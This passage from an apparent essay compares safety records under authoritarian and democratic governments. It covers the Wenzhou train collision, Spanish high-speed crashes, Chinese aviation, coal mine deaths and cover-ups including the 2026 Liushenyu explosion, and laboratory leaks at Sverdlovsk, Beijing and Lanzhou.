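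The democracies had a mixed record of learning from accidents. France passed a law in 2003 that restricted building around dangerous plants and allowed the state to buy out some of the nearest residents. In the United States, the Chemical Safety Board asked the workplace safety regulator in 2002 to extend its main chemical rules to more substances that can react violently. The regulator had not done so by the time of the explosion in West, Texas, and those rules did not cover the ammonium nitrate there.

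None of this gives an accident rate. The Christian Science Monitor cites a Chinese blogger's count of 13 other chemical explosions in China in 2015 before Tianjin, with ten deaths between them. That count may be high partly because China's chemical industry is so large. By the late 2010s, the country accounted for about two-fifths of the world's chemical sales.

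## The Wenzhou train collision of 2011 and Chinese transport safety

Unlike China's chemical industry, its high-speed railways have had only one major disaster, a collision near the eastern city of Wenzhou on 23 July 2011, even though the network has since become by far the largest in the world. Chinese airlines have a similarly good record. Both industries have achieved this even though officials have been secretive about crashes, which counts against the idea that safety depends on openness.

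### The collision

Railways commonly detect trains with track circuits. A weak current runs through the rails, and a train's wheels divert it, which shows that the section is occupied. Engineers try to make this equipment fail-safe, so that if a part breaks, the signals turn red and trains stop.

At about 19:30, lightning blew a fuse in the LKD2-T1, the control equipment at Wenzhou South station. The equipment kept using the last readings from before the fuse blew, when the track was empty, so a signal stayed green whether or not a train was there. A station technician noticed faults on three sections of track but missed the fourth, according to Railway Gazette.

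Zhang Hua, a dispatcher in Shanghai, warned the driver of train D3115 about the faults and told him to continue by sight at less than 20 km/h if he met a red signal. The automatic protection system then stopped the train, which had 1,072 people aboard, in the faulty section, and for more than seven minutes the driver could not restart it. He called Zhang six times without getting through.

Zhang, a dispatcher, was handling about ten trains in the storm, and his screen showed the track ahead as clear. At 20:24 he sent a second train, D301, down the same line with 558 people aboard. Nobody told its driver about the signal faults. Five minutes later the first train, D3115, began to move, reached a section where the signalling worked and appeared on the dispatchers' screens. A dispatcher radioed a warning, but D301 ran into the back of D3115 at 99 km/h. Carriages fell about 20 metres from a viaduct.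 The crash killed 40 people and injured 172.

The staff could have stopped all the trains until they understood the fault. *Boss Rail*, a New Yorker article (Osnos, 2012), quotes Wang Mengshu, a deputy head of the investigating committee, as saying that they "didn't dare". After power failures on the new Beijing–Shanghai line embarrassed the ministry, managers had warned railway staff that delays could reduce their bonuses.

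### The official report and the rush to build

The government published its findings on 28 December, after missing a deadline of 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011). The design institute responsible for the LKD2-T1 signalling equipment had not set up a proper development team or carried out a full assessment. The institute belonged to a state-owned signalling company, which had developed the equipment in about six months. The railway ministry then allowed the equipment to be installed at Wenzhou South before testing was complete, as Han (2012) describes. The equipment won first prize in the industry's awards for new technology.

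The report ran to about 50 pages, included recorded conversations between the drivers and dispatchers, and blamed 54 people. China Real Time Report's *Wenzhou's Black Box* (2011) called this extraordinary for the Chinese government. But the investigators did not explain exactly how lightning could disable such important equipment, or whether the same faults existed elsewhere. The second omission is worse, because railways across the country had installed the same equipment.

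Liu Zhijun, the railway minister from 2003, was first on the list of people to blame. He had taken charge of a plan for 12,000 km of high-speed line, more than the rest of the world had put together. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government raised the target to 16,000 km by 2020. The Beijing–Shanghai line opened a year early, in time for the Communist Party's ninetieth anniversary.

Liu's ministry built the lines, ran the trains, regulated itself, and even had its own police and courts. The Soviet nuclear industry before 1984 and Japan's before 2012 had a similar conflict of interest, but Liu had more power to silence critics. When Zhao Jian, a transport professor in Beijing, publicly objected to the pace of construction, Liu summoned him and advised him to keep quiet.

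The Party had removed Liu for corruption in February 2011, five months before the crash. In July 2013 a court gave him a suspended death sentence for taking bribes, according to the Library of Congress' *Trains and Corruption in China, Part II* (2013). This made him convenient to blame, as many Chinese internet users pointed out. The published findings attribute the faulty equipment to hurried design and poor testing, so the pace of construction and the lack of an outside regulator probably explain the crash better than Liu's bribes.

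### The buried train

During the recovery, workers dug a pit beneath the viaduct and pushed the front of a train and pieces of carriages into it. Many people thought officials were destroying evidence. A railway worker told a Chinese newspaper that the site was too cramped for heavy equipment and that crews had also buried wreckage after a crash in 2008 (zynews.cn, 2011). Investigators soon had the wreck moved to another station for examination, according to an earlier zynews.cn report. The burial therefore doesn't prove a cover-up, but it was a reckless way to treat evidence. Lu, Shen and Zhu's *End of the high-speed myth?* describes how crews had broken up and removed the wreck within 48 hours.

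Users of Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, broke the news of the crash. Propaganda officials told editors, "Do not question, do not elaborate." They also told reporters to stay away from the scene and write upbeat stories, according to Index on Censorship. One such story described the rescue of a two-year-old girl after 21 hours, but it backfired because rescuers had already called off the search. When asked about the buried carriages, the ministry's spokesman offered an explanation and added, "Whether or not you believe it, I believe it." Internet users turned the phrase into a joke. Earlier that month, the spokesman had boasted that Chinese high-speed technology was far superior to Japan's, according to China Media Project.

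The anger had some effect. Premier Wen Jiabao visited the site and promised that the inquiry would "stand the test of history", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China pledges open, transparent inquiry of train crash* (2011). The cabinet later criticised the ministry for releasing information too slowly, AFP's *China blames design flaws for rail crash* (2011) reported. But a year after the crash, officials ordered the state press not to visit the site, and police followed and filmed a survivor who tried to.

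### Changes and the record since

The day after the crash, the new railway minister ordered a two-month safety check, an example of campaign-style enforcement (a short, intense drive ordered by senior officials). *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (Xin, 2011) reports that the cabinet decided on 10 August to lower train speeds. The top speed fell from 350 to 300 km/h. The ministry also recalled 54 trains to test sensors that could stop them unnecessarily. These measures had little to do with the cause of the crash, since D301 was travelling at less than 100 km/h and the sensors would at worst have delayed trains.

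After the crash, the government admitted that it had expanded the rail network too fast and reviewed its construction plans, according to Yang and Cao (2012), in *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?*. *Review of Practices of Safety Assurance in Chinese Railway* (2015) describes how suppliers and regulators adopted European standards for proving that railway equipment is safe. In March 2013 the government abolished the railway ministry, an event covered in The New Yorker's *Does Fall of China's Rail Ministry Signal New Future for Nation* (2013). The ministry had both run the trains and regulated them. A state company took over the trains, and a separate agency under the transport ministry became the regulator, though both still answered to the same government.

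By the end of 2025 the high-speed network had passed 50,000 km, and some trains had been running at 350 km/h again since 2017. China's high-speed trains carried more than three billion passengers in 2024 and over 20 billion since 2008. Apart from the 40 deaths at Wenzhou, the only publicly known death in an accident aboard one of these trains was that of a driver whose train hit a landslide in Guizhou in June 2022. The total of 41 deaths is about two per billion trips. Another crash like Wenzhou is unlikely to have been kept secret, because hundreds of passengers would have had phones.

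Railway workers face more danger than passengers, and passenger figures don't include their deaths. In November 2025, a test train on an ordinary line near Kunming hit a group of track workers and killed 11.

In August 2011, a commentary published by the Carnegie Endowment called Wenzhou a "canary in the coal mine" for China's ambitions and warned that nuclear power could be next. In the fifteen years since, no comparable high-speed crash or serious reactor accident in China has become public, so the prediction has held up poorly, although the worry was reasonable at the time.

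### High-speed crashes in democracies

| Accident | Deaths | What failed | Earlier warning | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eschede, Germany, 1998 | 101 | A wheel's steel tyre broke, and the train derailed and hit a bridge | Hanover's tram operator had found cracks in similar wheels | New wheels; trial of three engineers ended without a verdict |
| Santiago de Compostela, Spain, 2013 | 80 | The driver, distracted by a phone call, took an 80 km/h curve at about 180 km/h, with no system to brake the train | A senior driver had warned about the curve in 2011 | The EU's rail agency found that the official inquiry was not independent |
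| Adamuz, Spain, January 2026 | 46 | A rail broke, and a derailed train collided with another | The drivers' union had complained about the state of high-speed tracks | Investigation still open |

All three accidents followed warnings, and all three happened in democracies with plenty of money and experienced engineers.

The rail at Adamuz broke at a weld joining a section made in 1989 to one made in 2023, according to Barbotta (2026), in *Adamuz train crash*. Investigators estimated that the break might have gone unnoticed for about 22 hours because the line had no means of detecting it, El Español reported in *La AITAT cree que el choque de Adamuz fue por una rotura* (2026). The investigators issued a first recommendation before completing their final report. On 28 October 2026, before the Adamuz crash had been fully explained, two high-speed trains collided near Urda, on the same line.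 By the next day the toll was 69, according to Kent (2026), in *What caused the deadly train crash in Spain?*.

Spain's high-speed trains have a much higher death rate than China's. The two crashes of 2026 killed at least 115 people. Spain's high-speed trains have carried fewer than a billion passengers since the first line opened in 1992, so the rate is more than 115 deaths per billion trips, over 50 times China's figure.

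But Spain is in this comparison because it had crashes. Japan's high-speed trains, the Shinkansen, have carried more than 10 billion passengers since 1964 without a passenger dying in a collision or derailment. (Osnos mentions one death, of a passenger caught in a closing door.) Japan and Spain together have had two fatal collisions on their high-speed lines in roughly 11 billion trips, and China has had one in 20 billion. If every trip had been equally risky, the chance of at least two of these three collisions happening in the democracies would have been about 29%. These figures cannot show that China's trains are safer than those of democracies in general, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that authoritarian states always run complex technology badly.

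Another reason for caution is that most of China's high-speed lines opened after 2008, while the line through Adamuz dates from 1992. China has not yet had to maintain thousands of kilometres of thirty-year-old high-speed track, work that is less prestigious than opening new lines.

The difference in disclosure is clearer. Spanish investigators published a first report on Urda the day after the crash, estimating the collision speed at 140 to 200 km/h (Bustos, 2026, *AITAT details Urda accident in first report*). In November they warned publicly that unresolved safety flaws could cause another disaster (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026, *Adamuz accident investigators warn of risk of another tragedy*).

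Spain's system has problems too. The Adamuz investigation will take more than a year, according to Europa Press' *La investigación del accidente de Adamuz (Córdoba) se extenderá* (2026). El Español's *Una investigadora del accidente de Adamuz denuncia cambios en informes técnicos* (2026) reports that an investigator accused superiors of altering technical reports and that the head of the investigating body denied it. It is hard to imagine a Chinese investigator making that accusation in public and the head of the agency having to answer it.

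### Chinese aviation and flight MU5735

Chinese airlines were among the most dangerous in the world in the early 1990s. In 1992 a crash at Nanjing killed more than 100 people and another near Guilin killed 141. In 1994 a Soviet-built Tu-154 broke up near Xi'an, killing all 160 aboard, after mechanics had connected parts of its autopilot the wrong way round.

The government then grounded some airlines' older aircraft, merged weak carriers and rewrote its safety rules to follow American ones. Airlines bought Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and both manufacturers and the US Federal Aviation Administration helped train Chinese pilots, mechanics and inspectors. The accident rate fell sharply while the government remained authoritarian. After a crash in August 2010 that killed 44 people, Chinese airlines went more than 11 years and about 100 million flight hours without another fatal crash.

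That run ended on 21 March 2022, when China Eastern flight MU5735, a Boeing 737-800, dived into a hillside in Guangxi and killed all 132 people aboard. International rules call for a final report within a year if possible, and otherwise an interim statement on each anniversary. China's investigators issued short statements in 2023 and 2024 that gave no cause, and they published nothing on the third anniversary. Officials refused a request for information, saying its release could endanger national security and social stability. After four years the investigators still had no answers to offer, according to Koya (2026), in *Cuatro primaveras a posteriori del mortal percance volátil de China Eastern*.

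The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2022 that American officials thought someone in the cockpit had deliberately put flight MU5735 into its dive. China has not confirmed this. When a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner in the French Alps in 2015, killing 150 people, a French prosecutor announced the cause within two days. Investigators published their final report within a year and recommended changes to how airlines deal with pilots' mental illness. If something similar happened on MU5735, other countries' airlines have lost the chance to learn from it.

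### Why safety and secrecy can coexist

The US Navy's reforms after the loss of the Thresher showed that engineers can fix problems the public knows little about. Airlines can likewise use recordings from ordinary flights to find dangerous habits among pilots, and a regulator can act on them without telling passengers.

Foreign involvement probably helped as well. American and European regulators had already approved most of the aircraft that Chinese airlines fly, and the manufacturers hear about faults from customers in many countries. Chinese officials can keep a report from the public, but they would find it much harder to hide a defect in the Boeing 737 from Boeing. The equipment at Wenzhou South had no comparable outside check.

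China's leaders also have strong reasons to keep trains and airliners safe. Officials and the urban middle class ride them, and a crash is hard to conceal and humiliating for a prestige project. The pursuit of prestige can also lead to reckless deadlines, as it did on Liu's railway, and a priority AI project might face the same danger. After 2011 the leadership had the money and a motive to correct the problem. It had much less reason to be embarrassed by the deaths of workers in remote places.

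## Coal mine deaths in China

According to official figures, coal mining deaths in China fell from about 6,000 a year in the early 2000s to 225 in 2020. Some of that fall may not be real, because mine owners and local officials hide accidents. It is still the strongest evidence that an authoritarian state can become much safer, even where the powerful are not at risk.

### How far the death rate fell

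China mined far more coal in 2020 than in 2001, so deaths per tonne fell even faster than the number of deaths. *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups* (Yang, Krul and Sims, 2022) cites official rates of 3.85 deaths per million tonnes in 2001 and 0.08 in 2019.

In 2001 the head of China's safety bureaucracy admitted that the country's coal mine death rate was 11 times Russia's and 15 times India's, according to Jia and Nie (2011). Their paper, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, also reports that in 2007 at least 3,598 miners died in China, which produced 41.1% of the world's coal, and 34 died in the United States, which produced 18.7%. China's death rate per ton of coal was therefore about 48 times the American rate.

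Between 2017 and 2019, China's official death rate fell from 0.11 to 0.08. India's was a little under 0.1 and the American rate was about 0.02. China had caught up with India, a large, poor democracy, and had moved much closer to the United States, a rich one. The comparison with India may be unfair to China, because India gets most of its coal from open pits, which are safer than the underground mines that produce most of China's.

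China's record also looks better when deaths are measured per worker instead of per tonne. Shanxi province has some 800,000 mine workers and produced 1.3 billion tonnes of coal in 2025, or about 1,600 tonnes per worker. An American miner produces several times as much, so the gap between the two countries' death rates largely disappears when measured per worker, provided the Chinese figures are right.

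Progress has been uneven since then. The official rate reached 0.044 in 2021, rose to 0.094 in 2023 and fell to 0.059 in 2024.

### Why the mines became safer

The government began by closing small mines. Townships and villages ran tens of thousands of them in the 1990s, with death rates almost ten times those of large state mines, according to research that Yang and colleagues cite. The government ordered several rounds of closures from the late 1990s, and from 2006 it pushed large state companies to take over or merge the small mines that remained.

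Closing small mines lowers the average death rate even if no mine changes its methods. If small mines produce half of a country's coal with ten deaths per million tonnes, and large mines produce the other half with one, the average is 5.5. If the small mines' share drops to a tenth, the average falls to 1.9. But closures cannot explain all of China's improvement. In Jia and Nie's data, the most important state mines averaged about 2.5 deaths per million tonnes between 1995 and 2005, so large mines must also have become much safer for the rate to reach 0.08.

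Money explains part of that. Richer companies could buy machines to replace workers at the coal face and equipment to drain and monitor gas. Deaths also became more expensive. Before 2004, a dead miner's family received about 20,000 yuan ($2,500) on average. New rules that year set a minimum of 200,000 yuan, and the standard had reached about 620,000 by 2012. Meanwhile, young men could find jobs in the cities, so mines had to compete for workers who were less willing to accept the danger.

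Regulation also changed. In the 1990s at least six ministries had some responsibility for safety in small mines. A separate national inspectorate took over from 2000, and mines needed six licences to operate. Officials' promotion and pay came to depend partly on whether mining deaths stayed within set limits, both in total and per tonne of coal.

Much of the enforcement has come in short campaigns, and their effects tend to fade. Yang and colleagues cite a simulation in which harsher penalties stopped illegal mining for a while. But inspections were costly, so inspectors eased off and illegal mining returned, which led to another round of punishment.

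A democracy that grew as fast as China would probably also have bought safer machines and paid miners more. Authoritarian rule may have made the closures easier, since Beijing imposed them despite resistance from local governments, owners and miners. Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributed, but a change in who supervised the mines let researchers test one of them.

### What happened when the provinces took over

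In March 1998 the central government handed 94 key state coal mines to the provinces, partly because the mines were losing money. The provinces took over both management and safety supervision. In February 2001 the central government took back safety supervision but left management with the provinces.

Jia and Nie compared death rates at these mines in 22 provinces during three periods:

- 1995 to 1997, when Beijing managed and supervised the mines;
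- 1998 to 2000, when the provinces did both;
- 2001 to 2005, when the provinces managed the mines and Beijing supervised them.

They found that the death rate was higher under provincial supervision by about half its average level, or roughly 1.2 deaths per million tonnes.

Their explanation is collusion, which they set out in a simple model. A mine owner can use a safe method or a cheaper, dangerous one that causes an accident with probability *p*. The dangerous method needs a local official's permission, which the owner buys with a bribe. If an accident happens, there is a probability *m* that the central government finds out and fines the owner an amount *f*. The owner gains from the bribe if

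extra profit after paying the bribe > *m* × *p* × *f*.

If the chance of an accident is 2% a year, half of all accidents come to light and the fine is 20 million yuan, the expected fine is 200,000 yuan a year. The dangerous method is then worthwhile if it adds more than that to annual profit. The official similarly weighs the bribe and any extra tax revenue against the chance of losing a career. Giving the provinces a larger share of the revenue makes collusion more attractive to officials.

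Because an illegal bargain also requires trust, Jia and Nie reasoned that an official born in the province would find it easier to make one. They traced the careers of all 71 vice-governors responsible for safety. Between 1998 and 2000, the death rate was about twice as high in provinces where the vice-governor was a native. There was no such gap before 1998 or after 2001. Provinces with more newspapers per person had lower death rates, which fits the model because press coverage makes detection more likely.

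The comparison between native and outside officials is the better evidence. Every province changed systems at the same time, so anything else unusual about 1998 to 2000, such as the slump in demand for coal, could have raised deaths everywhere. But a slump would not explain why deaths rose so much more under native officials. The published version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017), says only that provincial control is "correlated with" higher death rates.

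Jia and Nie got similar results when they compared deaths under the same official during provincial and central supervision. They also dropped officials whose predecessors had been demoted, in case Beijing had sent natives to the most troubled provinces, and this made little difference. Concealment is unlikely to have created the effect, since provinces could hide deaths most easily when they supervised the mines themselves. But 22 provinces is a small sample, and the results were weaker under a stricter statistical test.

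China was authoritarian in all three periods, so regime type cannot explain the change. The study suggests that safety depends heavily on whether inspectors answer to people who profit from the mine. A democracy could make the same mistake, as Japan did with its nuclear regulator.

### How many deaths could be missing

Yang and colleagues doubt the official story of success. They used investigation reports, court judgments and news stories to collect 180 cases in which someone had concealed a mining accident or understated its death toll. The accidents killed 1,053 people in all.

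In 85% of the cases, those responsible tried to hide the whole accident. In the rest, they admitted the accident but underreported the deaths, usually lowering the count just enough to put it in a less serious category. In 2013, for example, an explosion at the state-owned Babao mine killed 36 miners, but the first report listed 29 deaths, just below the 30 at which the central government investigates.

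Fully licensed mines accounted for 68% of the cover-ups, so closing illegal mines would not end them. Local officials clearly helped in 17% of cases, including four of the five with at least 30 deaths. After a 2005 explosion killed 36 miners in Shanxi, the mine's owner moved 17 of the bodies to Inner Mongolia with county leaders' approval.

Owners also bought families' silence, typically for two to three times the standard compensation. After three men died at the Baiyun mine in Hunan in 2013, the owner offered each family 1.3 million yuan. Each received 1 million yuan at once and would get the rest in instalments if the deaths stayed secret for five months. The families declared that the men had died of a stomach disease.

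Only 27% of the accidents came to light within two days, when rescuers have the best chance of finding survivors. When investigators found a cover-up, they usually imposed fines. They closed or suspended the mine in only 11% of the 80 cases with an official report.

Yang and colleagues also draw on a 2015 paper by Geng and Saleh, who challenged what they called China's "new safety narrative". Geng and Saleh pointed out that official statistics often leave out subcontracted workers, that small mines often fail to report accidents, and that officials label some accidents as natural disasters. Fisman and Wang have since found signs that local governments understate their figures to stay within their limits.

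This evidence shows that the official figures are too low, but not by how much. The 180 cases include only cover-ups that were exposed, and Yang and colleagues accept that they cannot estimate the total. It is still possible to calculate how much concealment would cancel the improvement.

| Deaths hidden, early 2000s | Deaths hidden, 2020 | True deaths a year, early 2000s | True deaths, 2020 | Change |
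|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6,000 | 225 | −96% |
| None | 90% | 6,000 | 2,250 | −63% |
| Half | 90% | 12,000 | 2,250 | −81% |
| None | 96% | 6,000 | 6,000 | None |

Even if officials and owners had hidden no deaths two decades earlier, they would have had to hide about 5,800 in 2020, or 16 a day, for the number of deaths not to have fallen. They certainly did hide some in the early years. Inspectors uncovered 89 concealed accidents with 204 deaths in 2006 alone, and unlicensed village mines were far more common then. Each death that went unreported in those years adds to the number that would have to be hidden now to cancel the fall.

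It would take even more concealment to account for the whole fall in the death rate. At the 2001 rate, mining China's 2019 output of nearly four billion tonnes would have killed about 15,000 miners. The official 2019 rate implies only about 300 deaths, so roughly 98% of the deaths would have had to be hidden.

The largest disasters are the hardest to hide, so they provide another check on the official figures. Several Chinese mine accidents in the 2000s killed more than 100 people each, and no accident since 2009 is known to have killed that many. The true toll today could plausibly be two or three times the official one, but it would have to be 27 times as high to match the early 2000s, which is very hard to believe.

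### The Liushenyu explosion, 2026

On 22 May 2026, a gas explosion in the Liushenyu coal mine in Qinyuan county, Shanxi, killed 82 people, left two missing and injured 128, according to Global Times' *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation* (2026). It was China's deadliest coal mine gas accident in more than a decade.

A board at the mine entrance showed that 124 people had gone underground that day, but the real number was 247. Xinhua investigated the discrepancy, and a Chinese news site later reposted its report with 凤凰网's *山西又一干部涉82死矿难被查* (2026). The company had two sets of mine plans and two monitoring systems, one for inspectors and one for actual production. The plans for inspectors left out whole working areas. Workers had built false doors for these areas from wire mesh and woven sacks, sprayed to look like rock. When inspectors arrived, someone at the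 entrance warned the men below, who shut the doors and smeared them with coal dust.

More than 100 of the workers had no locator, a card that transmits a miner's position, though news reports differ on the exact number. Caixin's *Deadly Mine Blast Exposes Hidden Operations in China’s Coal Sector* (2026) reported that 103 workers had no locator, while Sixth Tone's *82 Dead, 128 Injured in Shanxi Mine Explosion* (2026) reported that 103 had one. One miner told Xinhua that hardly anyone in his team of 18 wore a locator and that nobody had asked them to.

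The deception made the rescue harder because rescuers found tunnels missing from their maps and had to search every passage. Liang Jianwei, who was working three kilometres from the blast, told reporters that he received no order to leave until about 10 p.m. On the way out he passed unconscious colleagues, and his emergency oxygen, which should have lasted at least 30 minutes, ran out after seven or eight.

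Survivors also said that managers ignored or silenced gas alarms and that workers had covered sensors. Many of the men worked for subcontractors, who were paid by the tonne of coal or the metre of tunnel. According to *82人遇难2人失联* (王, 2026), the mine was producing coal while still under reconstruction.

#### What the authorities already knew

In April 2024 the National Mine Safety Administration put Liushenyu on a national list of mines with severe natural hazards because of its gas. The listing was not a judgment on the company's conduct. Regulators gave a more telling warning in 2025, when they fined the mine for hidden workings. They had penalised it at least five times in five years. Yet in January 2026 Shanxi officials placed it in the second-best of four safety categories.

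The owners had a strong financial incentive to carry on. A coal trader quoted in Caixin's *China Mine Blast Exposes Illegal Labor, Untaxed Coal Trade* (2026) estimated that the mine produced 3.6 million tonnes a year, three times its approved capacity. The untaxed surplus could have earned about 700 million yuan ($100 million) a year. This is one trader's guess, but even if it is several times too high, the profits would far exceed most fines. Under rules from 2015, a company that concealed the worst kind of accident faced a fine of up to 20 million yuan, which such a mine could earn in about ten days. In Jia and Nie's model, owners take the risk under those conditions.

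Other mines used similar tricks. In 2023, coal companies in 14 of China's 24 coal-producing provinces admitted having hidden workings, and a national campaign shut down 510 of them, according to China Youth Daily's *务必确定他在哪* (2026). The newspaper's interviews show how one safety rule encouraged mines to evade another. In 2023, regulators limited how many people could be underground on each shift. A miner in Henan said that team leaders got around the limit by sending some men down with old lamps without built-in locators. At a mine in Hebei, inspectors noticed a locator that had not moved for four hours and found that eight workers had left theirs in a tunnel to avoid setting off the overcrowding alarm.

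#### The investigations

The State Council set up an investigation team within days. By early June, Party and state investigators were looking into Zhao Yongjin, the county's Communist Party chief, who had inspected the mine a few months before the explosion (Zhang, 2026, *In China's coal country, party chief called to account*). They then investigated three county emergency officials, and after them the deputy head of the province's emergency department (Xinhua, 2026, *Emergency official under investigation after fatal north China coal mine explosion*).

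ABC News' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026) reported that the inquiry reached Hu Haijun, director of the national inspectorate's Shanxi bureau, in July. *国家矿山安全监察局山西局已有6人被查* (吴, 2026) reported that six people from the bureau were under investigation by 19 July. An investigation does not prove guilt, and the notices gave few details. Beijing had created the inspectorate so that local governments would not control supervision. If its Shanxi staff did protect the mine, central control had made collusion harder but had not ended it. Yang and colleagues had already noted that the inspectorate's local branches still relied on local governments for money.

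Shanxi responded with another campaign, this time against hidden workings, false monitoring data and corrupt officials. One county offered up to 2 million yuan to anyone who reported a hidden working area. The State Council appears not to have published its final report by early December 2026. In October, the authorities did publish findings on another coal mine accident, at Zhenxiong in Yunnan, and held 40 people responsible (卢, 2026, *云南镇雄煤矿事故调查报告公布 40名责任人被追责问责*).

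#### Does Liushenyu overturn the trend?

The explosion reverses only a small part of two decades of improvement. China mines more than four billion tonnes of coal a year, so 82 deaths add about 0.02 per million tonnes to the national death rate. The same explosion in 2020 would have raised that year's official toll from 225 to 307, still about 95% below the early 2000s level.

The accident weakens confidence in the figures more. Eighty-two deaths were too many to hide, and officials corrected the number of workers underground within hours. But if a falling rock had killed one of the unregistered men on an ordinary day, no official record would have shown that he was in the mine, and his employer could have paid his family to keep quiet. Most of the unregistered men were subcontracted workers, the group that Geng and Saleh warned was often missing from the statistics.

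Unreported coal distorts the death rate in the other direction. If Liushenyu mined three times its approved output, dividing its deaths by the declared tonnage would give a death rate three times the true one. The two errors partly offset each other in the national figures, but nobody knows by how much.

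## Laboratory accidents in China and elsewhere

Unlike the damage from a mine explosion, the harm from a laboratory accident can spread far beyond the site. A researcher who breathes in a virus at work may take it home on a train before anyone suspects an accident, and doctors may treat the first patients for something else. Governments may therefore fail to notice such accidents, but they can also hide them more easily than an explosion.

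### Biosafety levels

Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, and level 2 is for microbes such as *Salmonella*, which cause disease doctors can usually treat. At level 3, researchers handle microbes that can cause serious disease through the air, in rooms where fans draw air inwards and filters clean it before it leaves. At level 4, which is for viruses such as Ebola, they wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle the microbes inside sealed cabinets.

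Researchers often want to study dangerous material in a less protected room, and must first inactivate it by killing the microbe with heat, chemicals or radiation. *Art of the Kill*, a review of these methods, stresses that inactivation must be complete before anything leaves a level 4 laboratory. Incomplete inactivation has caused accidents in lower-level laboratories in China, the United States and Britain.

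### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million east of the Urals, began dying of anthrax. This bacterial disease mainly affects livestock, but people who inhale its spores usually die unless they are treated quickly. A secret military plant in the city, Compound 19, produced anthrax for weapons, although the Soviet Union had signed a 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

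Soviet officials blamed the anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat. Posters warned people not to eat uninspected meat, officials burned what they confiscated at checkpoints, and police shot stray dogs. The explanation was plausible because anthrax had long been present in the region, and sheep south of the city had died of it that month. In 1988 Soviet doctors repeated this explanation in the United States, where they reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several American colleagues thought the doctors had made a plausible case but wanted more evidence.

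Meselson's team was able to work in the city in 1992 and 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team reconstructed the outbreak after the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. They used gravestones, interviews with families, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and a list of the dead that the Russian government had drawn up to pay compensation. They identified 77 cases, 66 of them fatal. The autopsies indicated that the victims had inhaled the spores, as *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) had already reported.

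The team then worked out where 66 of the patients had been in the first week of April. Sixty had lived or worked in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 km away. Five patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes inside the strip that began on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the line for most of that day and rarely did during the rest of the month. The first patients fell ill on 4 April. Contaminated meat could not explain why the cases lay in a strip downwind of a weapons plant.

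The team estimated that between a few milligrams and almost a gram of spores had escaped, but could not establish how. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) repeats the usual account, in which someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, nobody replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours. That account comes largely from Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who was not at the plant. The death toll is also slightly uncertain, because the team interviewed nobody inside Compound 19.

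Secrecy probably led to more deaths. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that the military did not tell local health officials what they were dealing with. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax only on 11 April, and Meselson and colleagues' list of cases shows that at least 21 people had died by the end of that day. Spores can survive in the lungs for weeks before causing illness, so a warning on 2 April would have given doctors time to protect many people with antibiotics. In 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible.

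### Beijing, 2004

SARS, a lung disease caused by a coronavirus, killed 349 people in China in 2003. The next year the virus escaped from the National Institute of Virology in Beijing, part of China's Centre for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

Staff there treated the virus with detergents for 30 minutes in a level 3 laboratory, then used it in an ordinary laboratory for research on diarrhoea viruses. According to Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006) in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, nobody had tested whether the treatment worked or checked each batch. Investigators concluded that some of the virus had probably survived.

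Two laboratory workers developed SARS-like illnesses in early February. A graduate student studying a different virus fell ill on 25 March, and another researcher on 17 April. The student travelled home to Anhui province by train while ill. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. In all, 11 people caught SARS and officials quarantined 862.

China told the World Health Organization (WHO) about a suspected case on 22 April, the day after a test on the nurse suggested SARS. By the next day it had publicly linked the cases to the laboratory, as CIDRAP's *New SARS cases in China may stem from lab* (2004) shows. WHO praised the response that followed the alert but said it had not received all the details of the investigation, according to Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* (2004).

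The institute did much worse. The February infections came to light only during the investigation, although both workers had been in hospital, and Dhawan and colleagues suspect that the institute kept quiet about the cases. If anyone had followed up on the infections, the institute might have stopped using the material before the student caught the virus. On 1 July the government punished five officials, including the director of the CDC, who resigned. *Officials punished for SARS virus leak* (Zhang, 2004) reports that the CDC's mistakes included failing to report its sick researchers promptly.

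### Lanzhou, 2019

Fifteen years later, a much larger accident happened at a state-owned animal vaccine plant in Lanzhou, in north-west China. Between 24 July and 20 August 2019 the plant used expired disinfectant, so *Brucella* bacteria survived in the waste gas from its fermentation tanks. The wind carried them to a veterinary research institute and the surrounding district. The bacteria infect people with brucellosis, which rarely kills but can cause fever and joint pain for years.

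Two students at the institute tested positive on 28 November. In a notice on 26 December, Gansu provincial officials predicted that there would not be many infections and said that small doses of the weakened vaccine bacteria would not harm people's health. The official count of infections then rose for almost a year.

| Date of count | People tested | Positive for antibodies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | About 4,000 | About 200 |
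| September 2020 | 21,847 | 3,245 |
| Early November 2020 | 55,725 | 6,620 |
| 30 November 2020 | 68,571 | 10,528 |

The company at first covered up the leak and local officials played it down, according to *Lanzhou Brucellosis Leak Claims More Than 10,000 Victims* (2020), from the Chinese magazine Caixin. Thousands of people could not get a diagnosis for months and missed the best time for treatment. The city confirmed more than 3,000 infections the day after Caixin published an investigation in September 2020. Chinese journalists exposed a local cover-up despite censorship, but more than a year after the leak.

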